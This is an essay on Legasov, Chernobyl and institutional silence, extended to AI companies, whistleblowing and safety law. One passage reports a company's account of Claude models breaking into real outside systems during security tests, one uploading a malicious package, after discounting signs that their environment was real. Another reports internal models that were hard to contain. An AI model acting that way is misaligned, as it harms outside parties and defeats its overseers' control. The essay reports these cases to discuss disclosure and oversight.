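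The story about Sidorenko rests on Legasov's word, and in the memoir he gave reasons that had less to do with money. He said that people who worked with picked staff and carefully inspected equipment sincerely thought further safety measures were unnecessary, and that they disliked advice from outsiders. An engineer involved in the later Soviet reappraisal of the accident similarly told Nuclear Engineering International that Sredmash's "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" had led to arrogance. Bonuses and arrogance may both have played a part, but changing the bonuses would not have ended the arrogance.

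The bonuses don't explain the silence of senior people either. Anatoly Alexandrov, the institute's director, at first fought the decision to build without containment, and Legasov said he could prove this from documents. Alexandrov then gave way, on condition that the stations follow every regulation strictly, and spent the next 20 years demanding better equipment. Legasov said Alexandrov "didn't want to die for this philosophy" and called this "his only fault."

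That verdict is generous. Legasov also claimed that Alexandrov had nothing to do with designing the RBMK. But the institute was its Scientific Manager, and Legasov recalled in the memoir that the designers went to Alexandrov for support when they wanted to build more of the reactors. He described showing colleagues a 1985 American magazine article about how far Soviet nuclear technology lagged behind. Legasov thought the article was accurate, but Alexandrov asked a specialist on the United States to write a rebuttal, which never appeared. In *Former Academy President Aleksandrov on Chernobyl, Sakharov* (Beletskaya, 1990), an interview for the magazine *Ogonek*, Alexandrov blamed the plant's management and the outside firm that had planned the test.

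Legasov gave two accounts of what he had thought of the reactor. He told Adamovich that he had "always found" its design flaws "monstrous". In the memoir, he said that he had not imagined how dangerous the old reactors were, and that he had trusted the "giants" of the field to prevent anything serious. He also recalled that reactor specialists had disliked the RBMK mainly because of its cost and had, if anything, thought well of its safety. The memoir is more believable, partly because it flatters him less and partly because it fits the reassuring articles he was signing until a few months before the accident.

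Legasov said that a foreign customer finally brought containment to Soviet reactors. Finland wanted to buy a Soviet station, Loviisa, and refused to take it without containment. The Finns got it, and Soviet design institutes then began to include containment in new stations at home. Sidorenko had the same argument and better access, but the Finns had the option of buying elsewhere. Legasov thought that nothing would change while one institution had a monopoly on nuclear design. The Politburo had decided to set up a rival nuclear organisation in the Academy of Sciences, but he complained that the people who could have built it were in no hurry.

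### What Legasov held back

Legasov told Adamovich that this was "not for publication yet". Because nothing had changed, he said, if it came out "they will take both your and my head off", starting with his own. This was whistleblowing only in a weak sense, since Adamovich could do little with the information without Legasov's permission. Legasov was also raising his concerns with people in power through ordinary channels. He said he was writing another note to Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, to warn that a second Chernobyl was becoming more likely.

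Legasov's notes for a *Scientific American* article show that he wanted to admit that the world did not yet have safe nuclear energy, or even a finished concept for a safe reactor, and that current measures were probably not enough for the 28 reactors without containment. But he also wanted one of his colleagues to explain that "from the very beginning, the Soviet Union did not conceal anything". His explanation for the late announcement was that nobody had wanted to start a panic or give out wrong information. In fact Moscow said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April 1986, after Swedish monitoring stations had detected the fallout.

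Legasov's part in the evacuation of Pripyat is harder to judge. The Health Ministry's rules allowed local authorities to evacuate people who were likely to receive 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and required them to at 75. On the night of 26 April the expected dose in the town was below 10, so the doctors on the Government Commission objected to an evacuation. Sidorenko, also on the commission, insisted on evacuating at once, and Legasov supported him because they expected the dose to pass 25 the next day. Shcherbina sided with them, but the doctors did not sign until eleven the next morning.

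Legasov understood that the residents were leaving for good, but he advised Shcherbina not to tell them. Radiation was rising fast, and he thought people who knew they would never return would take too long to pack. He also admitted that he had not had the strength to say it. Officials would say only that they could not yet say how long residents would be away. As he remembered it, the announcement spoke of "a few days, maybe for a longer period", and people packed lightly.

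The practical reason is a good one, since about 45,000 people left in roughly two hours and lighter luggage carried less contamination out of the town. But it applies only to the hours before the buses left, and does not justify leaving people to find out for themselves afterwards. To his credit, Legasov also proposed, on the second or third day, that the commission set up a press group to issue at least daily bulletins on radiation levels and what people should do. The commission never created the group, though it did not reject the idea.

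### His last two years

Before the accident, when Legasov promoted other reactor types as safer, Slavsky called him illiterate. After it, he proposed a second protection system that would shut the reactor down by injecting gas. The designers accepted it reluctantly and put it off until the 1990s while they tried to make the control rods move faster. He had also started a programme to compare whole energy systems, and said in the memoir that the work now went on without him. He thought specialists at NIKIET and in his own institute were "after" him because he had criticised the RBMK. In 1987 he published part of his case in an article on the safety of modern technology in the party journal *Kommunist*.

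Legasov died on 27 April 1988, aged 51. The authorities announced his death two days later without giving a cause, and it emerged afterwards that he had taken his own life. People in the Soviet nuclear industry told Nuclear Engineering International that problems at home had played a part, while the magazine described the date as clearly significant. Others have pointed to his radiation exposure, his colleagues' hostility, or a wish to draw attention to nuclear safety. More than one of these explanations may be true, and neither the surviving passages of the tapes nor the other evidence shows which mattered most. It would be wrong to treat the passages as a farewell message.

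The tapes came too late to have prompted the main safety modifications to Soviet reactors, which were already planned in July 1986. When Legasov dictated his notes, he reported that engineers had already reduced the void coefficient to no more than one β. Containment on new stations dated back to the Finnish order. The Shteynberg inquiry and INSAG-7 came later, but the rod effect was public knowledge before *Pravda* printed extracts from the tapes. The extracts may have made it easier for Soviet engineers to criticise the designers openly. Showing a larger effect would require a decision or an inquiry that cited them, and INSAG-7 does not credit them with prompting its revision.

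His forecasts do not help measure his influence. He told Adamovich that, unless the authorities acted, the next nuclear accidents would happen at the Armenian station, at Kozloduy in Bulgaria and at Leningrad, which would "certainly explode". None of the three has had a major accident since, but Leningrad's RBMKs received the modifications made after Chernobyl, so he may have been right about the danger.

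## From a television drama to arguments about AI companies, 2019–2026

Most people who have heard of Legasov know him from *Chernobyl*, a five-part drama that HBO and Sky first broadcast in May 2019. Craig Mazin wrote it, and Jared Harris played Legasov. The best-known lines about lies and truth are Mazin's, and he invented the trial scene in which Legasov delivers most of them.

### The speech at the trial

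The series opens with Legasov asking "What is the cost of lies?", which Origins' *Chernobyl and the Cost of Lies* calls the show's central focus. He then hangs himself, two years to the second after the explosion. SlashFilm's *Jared Harris Knew HBO's Chernobyl Wasn't About Telling A True Story* notes that the real Legasov died a day later. In the last episode he testifies at the trial of the plant's managers. According to the text in American Rhetoric's *Valery Legasov Delivers Revelatory Concluding Remarks at Trial*, he tells the court that nobody in the control room knew the shutdown button could act as a detonator, because others had kept it from them. When the judge objects that this contradicts what he told foreign experts, he replies, "My testimony in Vienna was a lie." He says he was following orders from the KGB and the Central Committee, and that "every lie we tell incurs a debt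 to the truth."

Neither Legasov nor Shcherbina was at the real trial in July 1987, and the court tried six men, not the three shown in the series. In an interview quoted by JOE (2019), Mazin called the trial scene "enormous dramatic license that I took out of necessity". He said viewers would not have known or cared about the people who really spoke there, and that the trial took weeks and was "quite boring".

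Much of what the Legasov character says about the reactor is sound. A reviewer for Physics World found nothing alarming in the explanation and was pleased that millions of viewers would understand roughly how a reactor works. But the character reveals in open court a fault that the real Legasov passed over even on his own tapes.

Den of Geek's *Chernobyl* defends the scene as a way to dramatise real events that would have made poor television, namely Legasov's efforts to spread his account of the accident among scientists, both before his death and through the tapes. This is a reasonable defence of the drama, but it does not support using Legasov as a model whistleblower. He told the writer Adamovich that their conversation was not yet for publication, which is very different from telling a court.

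Historians had wider objections. Yuliya Komska and Alex Wellerstein, a historian of science, reviewed the series separately for the *American Historical Review* (Komska and Wellerstein 2019). Wellerstein thought its "fear of the bullet" atmosphere belonged to Stalin's time, not Gorbachev's. He also questioned its focus on Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, because the Soviet state had blamed him too. Komska noted that a firefighter's widow has to slip past heartless officials on screen, whereas in her own account strangers and friends treated her kindly. The exaggerations about radiation worried Wellerstein more than the historical errors did, but he credited the series with making a complicated accident understandable.

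The historical errors may matter more for arguments about AI, though. Legasov blamed the specialists' silence on lost bonuses, blocked careers and misplaced confidence. Viewers who think Soviet scientists kept quiet because they feared execution will see little resemblance to a company in San Francisco, although the real pressures were much closer to those of an ordinary employer.

### Who has applied Chernobyl to AI

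Published arguments about AI rarely name Legasov. Most of the prominent ones refer only to the accident, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, did in January 2025. Other writers use Chernobyl to predict how governments or the public would react to a disaster, which has little to do with candor.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the heads of leading AI companies say in private that they wish they could stop. He said one of them, whom he did not name, considered "a Chernobyl-scale disaster" the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Russell gave a similar account in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, where he said that investors would fire a chief executive who stopped alone. This is one man's report of a private conversation, so it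 is weak evidence of what the industry believes.

The history of the RBMK partly supports the unnamed executive's view, since the industry made serious changes only after 1986. But crews at other plants had never learned what the Leningrad accident revealed, which is a better argument for disclosing small accidents than for waiting for a large one.

AI executives worry about a catastrophe that would turn the public against their technology, according to a report in The Economist cited in Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expects such a catastrophe sooner or later, according to Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (2026). Angus's *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence* cites a Wired report that Chinese researchers have similar worries.

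The series influenced *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. It casts the reader as a guard who hears an argument in the control room and must decide whether to remove Dyatlov. The post also compares AI researchers with the engineers who designed the RBMK and approved its flaws to protect their careers. A commenter objected that the series had invented the argument and that the staff had no sign that night that the reactor was in danger. The author conceded that the 2020 explosion in Beirut was a better analogy, because officials there had exchanged letters for years about ammonium nitrate stored in a warehouse without removing it.

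The concession is sensible. An argument based on Dyatlov assumes that someone in the control room recognised the danger and was overruled, but the people who knew about the rod effect were in Moscow.

### Pay and silence

Money was central to Legasov's explanation of why specialists kept quiet, and OpenAI's exit agreements are a close parallel. William Saunders, who worked on AI safety there for three years, described them in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). Departing employees who said anything negative about the company risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current staff and refused to negotiate. Saunders pointed out that the company could fire a dissenter from its own Safety Advisory Group and then use such an agreement to stop that person from telling the public or the government.

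The agreements became public in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on them. By June OpenAI was removing some of the harsher terms and had set up an anonymous hotline for employees, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Also in June, a group of current and former AI company employees called for a "right to warn" the public about risks.

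This correction came much faster than any at Sredmash, but it did not remove the financial incentive. Current employees still hold shares whose value depends on the company's success, and the company can still dismiss them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company told him that a memo he wrote about security was the reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought this would be retaliation against a whistleblower if Aschenbrenner's account was true.

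### Known faults

Anthropic has been more open about at least some of its failures than Sredmash was about the Leningrad accident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it called their behaviour misaligned.

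Few companies would enjoy publishing that. However, Anthropic was also judging its own product, and outsiders depended on it for much of the evidence.

In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees also accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might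 slow down or hold back.

The Axios story can support either side. Employees knew about a danger before the public did, as Soviet specialists had, but they told a reporter while there was still time to act. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The parallel with the RBMK is weakest here because neither this story nor Anthropic's assessment shows a company hiding a specific fault, like the rod effect, from people who needed to know about it to operate a system safely.

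### Who checks the safety claims

AI companies largely inspect themselves, much as Sredmash did until 1984. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that checking safety claims is largely left to the companies or to evaluators they hire to test finished products. They are especially concerned about systems that a company uses internally for long periods, because regulators may never see them.

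The first draft of OpenAI's preparedness framework, a set of rules for measuring dangerous capabilities, left open whether the company would release a system rated a "Critical" risk, the highest level. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release "High" or "Critical" systems unless it could lower the risk. Sidorenko, by contrast, had argued for containment without success. OpenAI's chief executive still had the main say over whether a system was safe enough, however, and could overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Saunders says that many, perhaps all, of the people who spoke up have since left.

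### Buyers and regulators who can insist

Finland got containment by refusing to buy a reactor without it. Large customers of AI companies can also go elsewhere, but their task is harder because they can't check a model for a tendency to misbehave the way a reactor buyer can check the plans for a containment dome. They can demand test results, but they usually have to trust whoever ran the tests.

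Courts and insurers might apply similar pressure. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. They argue that American courts could likewise use voluntary AI safety standards to help decide what counts as reasonable care. This gives companies a reason to adopt such standards, although a court usually considers whether a company took reasonable care only after someone has been harmed.

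In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Sredmash's leaders, by contrast, were still defending the RBMK design to the Politburo after the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

The most specific law is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. A developer cannot punish these employees for reporting a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the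 company has broken SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers also cannot use contracts to prevent such reports, and the largest must offer an anonymous internal channel for them.

The California law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to the press, so an employee who spoke to Axios could not rely on it. It also would not have covered a conversation like Legasov's with Adamovich. Its main advantage is that it protects an employee who reports a grave danger even if no one has broken a law.

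In the European Union, the AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act, from 2 August 2026 under its original timetable. The directive also protects contractors and former employees. It can protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. But the person must be reporting a breach of EU law, so the directive may not protect someone who reports a serious danger that no rule covers. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

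US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to federal authorities, Congress or their employer, and would stop companies from making them sign those rights away. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

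### Objections to the comparison

Critics of the comparison can point out that Sredmash had a monopoly and state censorship, whereas AI companies have competitors and a free press. The OpenAI exit agreements are evidence for their view, since the company backed down soon after a journalist exposed the terms. But competition also gives companies a reason to play down problems that might delay a product or alarm investors, and a free press does not guarantee candor. Kierans and colleagues take their main nuclear example from Fukushima. Japan had private power companies and an independent press, but its system of nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 disaster.

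People also dispute the risks of AI more than they conceal them. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks, whereas the tobacco industry spread doubt about the harm its products caused. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd". No one at Sredmash said anything comparable in public before Chernobyl.

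Even so, general warnings do not replace specific disclosures, because a company can say that AI might end civilisation and still reveal little about what its newest model did in recent tests. Public warnings may also be milder than private ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to The Washington Times (2026). This resembles Shasharin's admission to the Politburo that he had known the reactor was unreliable, but that this was not in the papers.

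The objection to Legasov himself is harder to answer, because he was a senior insider who mostly spoke through authorised channels, and some people accused him of suppressing information. Moskvitin (2019) notes in *HBO’s ‘Chernobyl’* that Dyatlov and other critics said he had shifted the blame onto the plant's staff to protect the designers. Kyiv Post reports that the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson told a Moscow conference in 1991 that officials, on Legasov's instructions, had removed about six pages on the radioactivity released over Belarus. Wilson's account needs documentary support, but if it is true, Legasov censored the record.

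Saunders took his examples from the Manhattan Project. He admired Joseph Rotblat, who resigned once it was clear that Germany would not get an atomic bomb, and the scientists who signed Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms before using one. The LessWrong post discusses Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but argues that he and his colleagues could have done more. Szilard and Boisjoly also used official channels, but the petition never reached Truman and NASA launched the shuttle. Still, both men objected while a warning could have prevented the event, whereas Legasov put his name to articles that called Soviet reactors safe in the months before Chernobyl.

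Finally, fear of an AI "Chernobyl" could lead to bad regulation. Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the accident may have done more harm by discouraging the use of nuclear power. Wellerstein similarly worried that exaggerating the effects of radiation could cause panic and make a future emergency worse. These are good reasons not to rush rules after a disaster, but they are not reasons against requiring companies to report smaller failures. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
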